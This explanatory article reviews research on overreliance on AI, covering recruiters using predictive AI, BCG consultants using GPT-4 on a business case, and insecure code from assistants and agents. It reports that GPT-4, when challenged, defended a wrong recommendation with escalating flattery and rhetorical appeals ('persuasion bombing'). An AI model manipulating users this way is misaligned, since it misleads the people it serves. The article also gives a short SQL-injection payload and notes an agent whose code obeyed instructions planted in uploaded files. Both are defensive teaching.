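# Overreliance on generative AI in knowledge work

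## What overreliance means, and the experiment with recruiters

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system. It is a particular worry in knowledge work, which is non-routine and consists mainly of analysing, judging, writing or designing, as in consulting, recruiting or programming. Much of this work is now done with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code on request. An LLM's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that users often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. Their paper is one of the Microsoft reviews from which the definitions below come.

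Overreliance on automated systems is older than LLMs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it enough. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that linked this bias to errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system failed to flag).

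Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output. Under-reliance gets less attention but may well be more common, as a systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants overrode an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate, and their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time.

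All of this judges a decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. Suppose the AI predicts repayment for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a banker who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and over-relied once, even though the applications were the same. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person is right to defer, even in a case where the AI turns out to be wrong.

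### Why a better AI might lead to worse decisions

Grading reliance by outcome and grading it by strategy give different results in one of the best-known experiments on the subject, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). Dell'Acqua, of Harvard Business School, had professional recruiters screen job applications with AI advice of varying quality. The AI was a set of predictive algorithms, not an LLM. It estimated an applicant's mathematical ability and recommended an interview or a rejection. The title refers to drivers of self-driving cars, who stop watching the road because they so rarely have to intervene.

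Dell'Acqua starts from a small mathematical model. An applicant is either good or not, and is good with probability $p$. The machine issues a score $s$ between 0 and 1, with density $as^{a-1}$ for good applicants and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for the rest. The number $a$ is the machine's precision: at $a=1$ the score is pure noise, and as $a$ grows without limit the score gives the answer away. From the score, the recruiter works out by Bayes' rule the probability that the applicant is good:

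$$P=\frac{s^{a-1}p}{s^{a-1}p+(1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

The recruiter can then go with the likelier answer or check the application properly. A correct decision is worth 1, and checking subtracts $C$ from that value but, in the model, always leads to a correct decision. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the AI leaves enough doubt, with $P$ between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise AI pushes $P$ towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applications. Every error comes from an unchecked decision, and there are now more of these, although each is safer than before.

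The paper has no numerical example, so the one below is a calculation made here from its formulas, with $p=1/2$ and $C=0.2$. (The printed expression for joint accuracy uses $P$ for rejected applicants where it needs $1-P$; the figures correct for that.)

| Precision $a$ | AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Errors among unchecked cases | Recruiter and AI together are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
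| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 96.0% |
| 2.74 | 85% | 32% | 6% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1% | 98.8% |

When precision rises from 1.5 to 2, the AI's accuracy rises by ten points, but the pair's joint accuracy falls by 2.6 points. As precision increases further, joint accuracy reaches a minimum and then rises, which is the U shape that Dell'Acqua derives. With these particular values of $p$ and $C$, joint accuracy is practically the same whether the AI is right 75% or 85% of the time, the two levels he later used in the experiment.

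The recruiter in this model acts rationally and knows exactly how good the AI is. The recruiter's payoff (accuracy minus the effort of checking) rises at every step, from 0.81 in the first row to 0.98 in the last. The loss falls on an employer who cares about accuracy and does not bear the effort. The result also depends on what the recruiter does with the saved effort. In Qi and Wang's model, workers put it into additional projects, and a better AI then lowers joint performance only if the workers overrate it.

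### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year of experience on a freelancing platform. They earned their usual hourly rates, about 40 dollars on average, plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to call for an interview based only on mathematical ability.

This is an unusual way to hire an engineer, but it gives each decision a known right answer, which is often hard to get in research on AI advice. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills whose respondents had taken a mathematics test. Every applicant had a real score, which the recruiters could not see, and a decision was correct if it put the applicant on the right side of a threshold.

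Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One had no AI, one had a "Bad AI" that was right about 75% of the time, and one had a "Good AI" that was right about 85% of the time. The fourth received the true answers, presented as predictions. The Good and Bad AIs came from an earlier study in which some 400 software engineers wrote algorithms for the same data. The Good AI was the best of these algorithms, and the Bad AI blended two middling ones. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their AI was. They then assessed four applications without AI and eight with it, with feedback after each, before the 32 used in the analysis. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

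He measured accuracy in two ways: whether the decision was correct, and a score that also counts the recruiter's stated confidence, from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). The table gives the average for the group without AI and, for the other groups, that average plus the paper's regression estimates.

| Group | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Ten-point accuracy | Seconds per application |
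|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% AI | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect predictions | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than recruiters with the 85% AI. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, with a p-value of 0.52 (0.51 with extra controls), so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. The headline finding is based on the ten-point measure, for which the p-value was 0.06 (0.05 with the extra controls).

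The evidence on time is much stronger, but it does not quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI; the difference of 1.4 seconds is well within the noise. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more. So the worse AI made people slower and perhaps more careful, while the better AI did not make them less diligent than they would have been alone. The model cannot produce this pattern, because in it a recruiter without AI checks everything, and any AI can only reduce the effort. The extra time did not go into uncovering more information. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, and the number of clicks, about eight, did not differ significantly between groups.

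The paper does not report how often recruiters erred by rejecting right advice and how often by accepting wrong advice, but the rates at which they followed advice and were right allow a rough estimate. With the 85% AI, recruiters rejected right advice in about 18% of all decisions and accepted wrong advice in about 7%. With the 75% AI, the figures were about 23% and 1%. The split is only approximate, since 1% seems too low for people who were right 72% of the time unaided. Overreliance was higher with the better AI, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but most of the errors in both groups were under-reliance.

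### Does the conclusion hold?

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, has published the most detailed criticism. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) compares the recruiters with the AI working alone, which the original paper does not do. On its own, the 85% AI would have tied with the group given perfect predictions and beaten every other group. The recruiters who used it scored more than ten points lower than it would have alone. Those with the 75% AI spent extra time on the task but did only about as well as their AI would have without them. Collins concludes that people should leave simple prediction tasks like this one to the algorithm.

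By the strategy-graded standard, a recruiter who is right 72% of the time and knows that the AI is right 85% of the time should usually defer to it. The instructions mentioned that the AI's mistakes concerned close calls, so a recruiter could in principle do better by following it on the clear cases and looking hard at the rest. But that helps only if the recruiter is more accurate than the AI on the close calls, and no group beat its own AI by a meaningful margin. Recruiters who read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still overrode it in 15% of cases.

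The pattern is common. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises the result as showing gains where people outperformed the AI to begin with. Dell'Acqua would reply that firms are reluctant to hand hiring over entirely, partly because applicants learn to game the algorithms. If a person has to stay in the process, the comparison that matters is between the two AIs, and the argument depends on those p-values.

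Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that the adjectives had more effect than the numbers. If so, an employer could use the better algorithm and keep recruiters careful by describing it less favourably, but the experiment cannot test this because the wording and the quality changed together. He expects that the difference in accuracy won't replicate, but is more hopeful about the difference in time.

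A deeper problem is the assumption that a check always gives the right answer. The recruiters without AI relied only on their own checking, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua anticipates this and notes that the tension remains if effort merely improves accuracy, but how much remains depends on how good the checking is. Suppose a check in the worked example is right 72.3% of the time and replaces the AI's answer. At a cost of 0.2, a check is then hardly ever worth making, and when the AI improves from 65% to 75%, joint accuracy rises from about 67% to 76% instead of falling. A dip remains at the very bottom of the range, because a recruiter with a useless AI checks everything and scores 72.3%, which is better than 67%. A good AI can lower accuracy by discouraging checks only if those checks would have been more accurate than the AI.

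Two further claims in the paper need care. Dell'Acqua writes that experienced recruiters drove the benefit of the 75% AI. Their gain over working without AI was 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but both estimates are imprecise and he reports no test of the difference. He also writes that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved. But every group improved slightly, including the one without AI, and his tables show that the 75% AI group's lead over that group was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

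Popular accounts of the study claim more than it found. Mollick, in *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, writes that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with low-quality AI or with none. The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% AI scored slightly higher than recruiters without AI on both measures, though not by a statistically significant amount. Mollick also writes that recruiters with the high-quality AI followed it blindly, but they rejected about a quarter of its recommendations. In 2026 the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still called the advantage of the 75% AI "clear and striking".

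### Later evidence

The study remains a working paper. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua's 2026 article, lists it as a 2022 working paper, and as of December 2026 it seems to have no journal version, substantial revision or direct replication.

Some related evidence from hiring does point to overreliance. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, examined how biased LLM recommendations affect people choosing between job candidates. The study had 528 participants and used simulated LLMs, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). HR Dive reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often without AI or with neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, they adopted the AI's preference, and with severely biased advice, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.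 The experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people perform worse with a more accurate AI.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) reports the closest test of that idea. The researchers asked about 1,500 people online to judge whether factual statements were true, and showed them the probability that GPT-4o, an LLM, assigned to each. Much as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, people put in less effort when the AI was more certain, spending about 40% less time when it was certain than when it was most uncertain. More precise information from the AI still improved their decisions, because the loss of effort was too small to cancel the benefit. The participants' main failing was again under-reliance. They would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute their failure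 to do so almost entirely to the participants' overconfidence in their own judgement.

The participants were lay people checking facts, and a professional's private knowledge might add more. The best arrangement in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. It reached 74.9% accuracy, against 73.3% for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, people would still receive a fair share of the cases, but the gain over the AI alone would be negligible.

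## The experiment with BCG consultants using GPT-4

In the recruiting and fact-checking experiments, most people would have done better to follow the AI more often. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, had the opposite result on one of its tasks. Consultants with access to GPT-4, then the most capable LLM, were wrong more than twice as often as those without it, who were usually right. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) first reported the results as a working paper. Organization Science published a revised version in March 2026 with some different numbers, including the most quoted one.

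The participants were 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. In May and June 2023, 385 of them worked on product development and the other 373 on a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions for the main task: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

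Consultants who made an honest effort earned a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, but the bottom 5% of performers lost it, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. BCG helped design the tasks and collected the data, and three of the nine authors worked there at the time.

The researchers introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms performance, although both kinds look equally hard to people. After several rounds of pretests, they classed the product-development tasks as inside GPT-4's frontier and the business case as outside it.

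### Gains in product development

The first group had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 91% to 93% of the tasks, compared with 82% for those without it, and reached the last task about 25% sooner. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI scored the GPT-4 users' answers about 32% higher, at 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10 compared with 4.4.

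The working paper reported a gain in quality of about 40%, and later accounts such as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) repeat that figure. The revised paper used the same consultants' answers but had three graders per answer instead of two. With GPT-4 as the grader, the gain was 17% to 19%. Design students rated the individual shoe ideas only 12% to 14% more creative, but when they graded all 18 tasks, the gain was 36% to 39%. AI clearly helped, but the size of the measured benefit depends on who does the grading and what they grade.

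Consultants who scored lower on the baseline task improved more when they used AI. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) gives the published gains as 31% for the lower half and 11% for the upper half, while the working paper had 43% and 17%. These figures compare people who used AI with their own baseline scores, which probably exaggerates the difference, because some consultants land in the lower half after a bad day and would have improved without AI. Baseline scores also predicted later performance only weakly. Consultants who scored a point higher on the baseline task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main task.

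### The business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The second group advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to choose the brand that deserved investment to drive revenue growth, defend the choice and suggest how to develop the brand, all in a memo of 500 to 750 words. They had up to an hour to work from a spreadsheet of financial results by brand and notes from interviews with company insiders.

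The spreadsheet looked complete, but its figures alone led to the wrong brand. To find the right one, consultants had to combine the figures with details from the interviews that changed how to read them. The paper does not name the right brand or the decisive details. As an invented example, one brand's sales might grow fastest in the spreadsheet, while an interviewee mentions that most of the growth came from a one-off clearance sale.

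GPT-4 produced the wrong recommendation when given the instructions, the data and the interviews, which contained all the information it needed. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, it processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had designed the task "so that GPT-4 would make an error". The published version describes the task more mildly, as one in which consultants using GPT-4 would need to guide it to succeed.

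| Group | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of memo (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The two AI groups together were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less than the group without AI. (The published abstract calls this "19% less likely", but in relative terms the fall is about 23%.)

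The consultants who received the prompting overview did worst, although the overview was meant to help. The 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups is only weak evidence that the overview did harm (p = 0.08). There is stronger evidence that it changed how people worked, since those who had it finished the case almost five minutes sooner than the others with GPT-4 (p = 0.02).

In the product-development tasks, consultants with the overview also kept more of GPT-4's text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured this by counting the character edits needed to turn GPT-4's most similar reply into the submitted answer. On a scale from 0 (nothing kept) to 1 (an exact copy), the most common average score was about 0.87, which they describe as essentially copying and pasting. They caution that a consultant may also score high by refining the reply through good prompting before copying it. Consultants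 who copied more tended to get higher grades on those tasks. If the overview encouraged the same habit in the Kleding case, it would have hurt their performance there.

### Wrong recommendations that read well

Two sets of graders, BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business students, rated how clear, coherent and persuasive the Kleding memos were. The graders did not know which brand was right. The working paper called this rating "recommendation quality", even though a wrong recommendation could score well. The published article renamed it "subjective coherence quality".

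Memos written without AI scored 5.3 on average when they recommended the wrong brand and 6.0 when they recommended the right one. Access to GPT-4 raised the scores of memos with the wrong recommendation by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7, which is a point higher than memos with the right recommendation written without AI. These estimates are rough because only 20 people in the group without AI chose the wrong brand.

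A manager who reads the memo but not the interviews is in the same position as the graders. If only some of the team use AI, the most polished memos will come mainly from them, and in this experiment AI users were wrong 35% of the time, compared with 16% for consultants without AI. The manager could therefore be most confident about the memos that most need checking. Reading them more closely would not help much, because an argument can be coherent and still omit the decisive fact. The manager has to compare the recommendation with the interviews, which takes up some of the time that the AI saved.

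### Was it overreliance?

The random assignment shows that access to GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on this case, but the evidence on why is indirect. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard states as fact that overreliance was the reason. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report whether each consultant chose the right brand, but not whether the wrong choices matched GPT-4's advice, and they have no direct measure of checking. The shorter working times might reflect less checking, but GPT-4 also saves time by drafting the memo. In 2023 they wrote that consultants who did badly tended to adopt the output blindly, but the copying scores they cited cover only the product-development tasks.

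The experiment also had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so nobody knows how often it would have been wrong across many attempts. If it always recommended the wrong brand, about two-thirds of the consultants who used it rejected its advice, and at most 35% over-relied on it. If it was sometimes right, fewer consultants received bad advice, and a larger share of those who did must have accepted it.

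Overreliance is still the most likely explanation. The consultants with GPT-4 could have ignored it and solved the case as the others did, and "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" stresses that nobody needed its output to complete the task. They also had enough time, since on average they used about half of their hour.

Deferring to GPT-4 here was a worse strategy than deferring to the AI in the recruiting experiment. It would have made sense only if GPT-4 was right more often than consultants working alone, who were right 84.5% of the time, and the pretests had shown that it struggled. Dell'Acqua's theory about recruiters requires this situation, where a person's own check is more accurate than the AI. But the consultants did not know about the pretests and, unlike the recruiters, had no accuracy figure for the AI. Some may have had good reasons to trust GPT-4 from other work,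 so their mistake was not necessarily due to laziness.

The choice of task limits how far the result generalises. The researchers tested only one task outside the frontier, and they chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. The 19-point loss shows what can happen on such a task, but not how often consultants face one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that it was difficult to find a task on which consultants would consistently beat the AI, so consultants may not have faced many in 2023. In the published article, they acknowledge this limitation but argue that even a single task of this kind can do disproportionate damage if people rely on AI too heavily.

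The idea of a jagged frontier requires that the two sets of tasks looked equally hard to the consultants, but the experiment did not test this. One set was open-ended and the other had a right answer, and different consultants did each. The authors respond that consulting firms judge different kinds of work in different ways, and that 11 senior BCG partners confirmed that the tasks tested important skills. The Kleding case alone may be better evidence of jaggedness, because GPT-4 improved the argument and worsened the conclusion of the same memo. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable.

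The article calls the participants experienced, but about half had been at BCG for a year or less, and a footnote says the findings may differ for more senior managers. These newer consultants were about 12 percentage points less likely than the others to choose the right brand, after adjustment for experimental condition. The article does not report whether GPT-4 reduced their accuracy more than that of their colleagues.

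### What the chat logs show

The platform recorded every exchange with GPT-4, and Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several authors of the original study, have used these records in two follow-up papers from 2025. The first covers 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case, which matches the size of the two AI groups combined. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes the three ways of working that the researchers found:

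- **Cyborgs** (60%) worked with GPT-4 at every stage, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back.
- **Centaurs** (14%) did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for specific help. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.
- **Self-automators** (27%) handed over nearly the whole task, often in one or two prompts.

Centaurs chose the right brand most often, but their method may not be the cause. The consultants decided for themselves how to work, and better analysts may prefer to do their own analysis.

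The self-automators come closest to the popular picture of overreliance. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of them submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, which is about 12% of everyone with access to it. But there were about 66 self-automators and 85 wrong answers, so at least 19 or so came from people who were more involved in the work. Fortune (2026) reports that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and were convinced by its confident defence of a wrong answer.

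The second paper examines how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants tried to validate its answers. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a pattern of escalation that the researchers call "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first gave more statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. When the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship.

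*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244 consultants rather than 72. Both numbers could be right if 72 of the 244 challenged GPT-4. That would mean only about 30% tried to check its answers in the chat, though others may have checked them against the interviews, which the logs would not record. The study explains how checking could fail, but it is unclear how often it did, because Walsh does not report how many consultants dropped a correct objection because of GPT-4's replies.

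Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is an old model, that an LLM asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it as people do, and that the case may not have a correct answer at all. The objection about the model's age is more serious than the last one, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that 84.5% of the group without AI independently chose the brand that the designers considered right.

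### Has the frontier moved?

GPT-4 was almost three years old when the article appeared, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Kleding case with a newer model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic studies of AI trail current models, cautions that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". An old result may still hold for newer models, but only a new test can show whether it does.

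Plenty of evidence shows that the frontier has moved. In One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future*, a 2026 review of GPT-5.5, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, says that many tasks AI used to do badly, such as mathematics, are now trivial for it. Earlier models mainly made law students faster, but *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study in which newer tools, including the reasoning model o1-preview, also improved the quality and depth of their legal analysis. A current model might well detect the clue in the Kleding interviews. If it did so more reliably than the consultants, deferring to it would be sensible, and the same experiment could show a gain from using AI.

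Mollick also finds that the frontier is still jagged, and researchers recently found a weakness similar to the one in the Kleding case. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which researchers asked several LLMs for advice on workplace problems. The models tended to recommend whatever was fashionable in management instead of what suited the situation. The researchers called this "trendslop". They tested the models without human users, so their study does not show whether consultants would accept such advice. To find out whether the harm persists, researchers would need a case that current models still get wrong and people get right, and a group in which the AI works alone.

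## Programmers, code assistants and security errors

The BCG consultants could have checked GPT-4's answer against the interviews, but programmers usually check code by running it, and code that runs perfectly can still let an attacker in. Programmers over-rely on code assistants, AI tools that write or complete code, when they accept insecure code without noticing. Many of the best-known figures measure only how often the assistants write insecure code, not how often programmers accept it.

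A small example shows how a flaw escapes notice. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that adds a student to a database, and the assistant writes this:

```
db.run("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")")
```

With the name Maria and the age 20, the line adds Maria to the table, and an ordinary test passes. But the line pastes whatever the user types straight into the command. Someone could give their name as `x', 0); DELETE FROM students; --`. The quotation mark ends the name early, the next command deletes every student, and the two dashes make the database ignore the rest. (This version works only if the database accepts several commands at once, but there are subtler ones.) The attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The safe version passes the name separately, so the database never reads it as a command:

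```
db.run("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age])
```

Both lines look finished, and both add Maria. A programmer has to know about the attack or test the function with a hostile name to tell them apart.

### Three early studies

GitHub, a site where developers share code, released its assistant Copilot in June 2021. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) reported in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that about 40% of the programs Copilot completed were vulnerable, the figure that most later papers quote. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap where a careless completion would create a known kind of weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, which produced 1,689 valid programs.

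The 40% figure therefore applies to situations the researchers chose because they were risky, not to code in general. It may be too low for those situations, since the researchers checked each program for only one weakness. They did not check whether the programs worked.

Copilot's output depended heavily on the surrounding code. In one SQL task, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When Pearce and colleagues added a safe query elsewhere in the file, none of 18 were, and when they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. Adding a comment that asked for the work to be done "in a secure manner" didn't help, as 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. No programmers took part in the original study, so it could not measure overreliance.

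In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied 47 programmers, about 85% of them students. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 did not. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the internet. The researchers set six tasks but dropped one because its wording was too vague. The table gives the share of participants whose answer to each remaining task was fully secure, whether or not it worked.

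| Task | A typical flaw | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | Trivially breakable cipher | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | Unsafe source of random numbers | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | Links that lead outside the folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | SQL injection | 36% | 50% |
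| Format a number as text (C) | Number too large for its variable | 21% | 14% |

The group with AI did worse on four of the five tasks, but the other group was so small that each person in it counts for seven percentage points. The abstract calls the AI group's code "significantly less secure", which is true of some individual comparisons, such as insecure answers on encryption (p = 0.017). After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience, security training and student status, the difference across all tasks had a p-value of 0.056, and the difference on each individual task fell short of their stricter threshold for multiple comparisons.

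The result for SQL injection is even less reliable. In the paper's text, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group wrote vulnerable code (p = 0.041), but the results table lists 21% for the control group. With 21%, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

Perry and colleagues are cited at least as often for their findings on confidence. On every task, participants with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with AI and 2.0 without. The 2.0 average covers only the control-group participants with a known flaw in that task, at most six people.

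Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write safer code. On the folder task, those with secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5, and those with insecure answers at 4.0. The gap was larger on the signing task, but only one person using the assistant solved that task securely. People with security experience copied less of the output on most tasks. On the database task, they copied 7% of it, compared with 25% for the others.

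The way people prompted was also correlated with how secure their code was. Those who supplied function declarations or asked for small helper functions were more likely to end up with secure code, while those who repeatedly gave the assistant its own last answer did worse. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security. Participants who changed the setting that controls how varied the output is gave insecure encryption answers 20% of the time, compared with 70% for those who left it alone, though this may only mean that better programmers experiment more.

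People can over-rely on a code assistant even when they check its work. One participant fixed a missing import in the assistant's code for signing messages, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code, which worked correctly but was insecure.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found much less to worry about. The study gave 58 participants, nearly all students, two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half had an AI assistant that completed their code as they typed. Three researchers who didn't know which participants had used AI then reviewed the programs together and counted the security weaknesses.

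The paper concludes that people with AI produced severe bugs at a rate "no greater than 10%" above those without it. Sandoval and colleagues had decided in advance that 10% was the largest increase they would tolerate, and they tested whether they could rule out a bigger one. Some later accounts, such as *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, misreport this limit as a finding of 10% more bugs. The test ruled out a bigger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The measured rate per line of code was lower with AI, but people with AI wrote longer programs and had slightly more severe bugs per function, 2.2 compared with 2.1.

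### Why the results differ

The participants probably don't explain why the results differed, since both experiments relied mainly on students. The tasks differed more. Sandoval and colleagues used only C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. To encrypt or sign something safely, a programmer has to choose the right library and settings. People without AI had to look these up and might see a warning in the documentation, which people with AI could skip. The typical bugs in the shopping-list task came from forgetting to check a pointer or the length of a text, mistakes students also make without AI.

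The tools also differed. The assistant in the Perry experiment was in a separate window and could return a whole solution to paste in. The one in the shopping-list experiment offered at most about 250 characters at a time, inside code the student was already writing. Its users also had two weeks, compared with two hours in the Perry experiment. Either difference could have made people read more carefully, but neither experiment varied the tool or the time limit. The samples were also so small that chance could account for much of the gap.

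In the shopping-list experiment, Sandoval and colleagues traced 564 bugs in the AI group's programs. About 200 came from suggestions that the students accepted, sometimes with edits, and the students wrote the other 356 themselves. Judged by outcome, the students over-relied on AI each time they accepted one of those bugs. But the AI supplied about a third of the code and about a third of the bugs, so its suggestions were roughly as buggy as the students' own work, and accepting them was no worse a strategy than typing. It probably was a worse strategy for encryption, where people wrote secure code twice as often without AI.

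### How secure is the code from current models?

Developers now often use coding agents, which write, run and test whole programs with little supervision. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these agents on 450 tasks. They produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best.

The benchmark's instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because its code would carry out instructions planted in an uploaded file.

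When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 25% to 46%. Two other models gained 16 or 17 points, and a fourth hardly changed. The reminder helped least with rules that depend on how people will use the software, such as who should be able to see which data.

These rates are weak evidence about everyday code. Wu and colleagues built every task from a real vulnerability, so human developers had already got each one wrong at least once. The team favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to fix, and the agents sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

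Results are far better on other tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 5.5, wrote working, secure code 87% of the time on 48 tasks without being asked to make it secure. On BaxBench, in which researchers attack web-server programs to test their security, the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56% in the published results and 61% when *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) repeated the test.

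Other estimates come from studies of code that developers have published. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an analysis of public GitHub projects that found weaknesses in 30% of Copilot's Python snippets and 24% of its JavaScript snippets. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a larger study in which Python had the highest rate, with a detectable weakness in 12% of AI-attributed Python files.

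How often insecure code is found depends on how it is checked. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes a set of Copilot samples in which an automatic scanner found the expected weakness 18% of the time and human inspectors found it 74%. A single rate for "AI-written code" would mean little, and the figures above can't be compared to show whether models are improving. They do show that even recent models write working but insecure code often enough for review to matter.

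### Do programmers catch the flaws?

Two controlled studies from 2026 again compared people with and without AI, and neither found a significant difference in security. Both used new tasks, so they are not exact replications of the earlier experiments.

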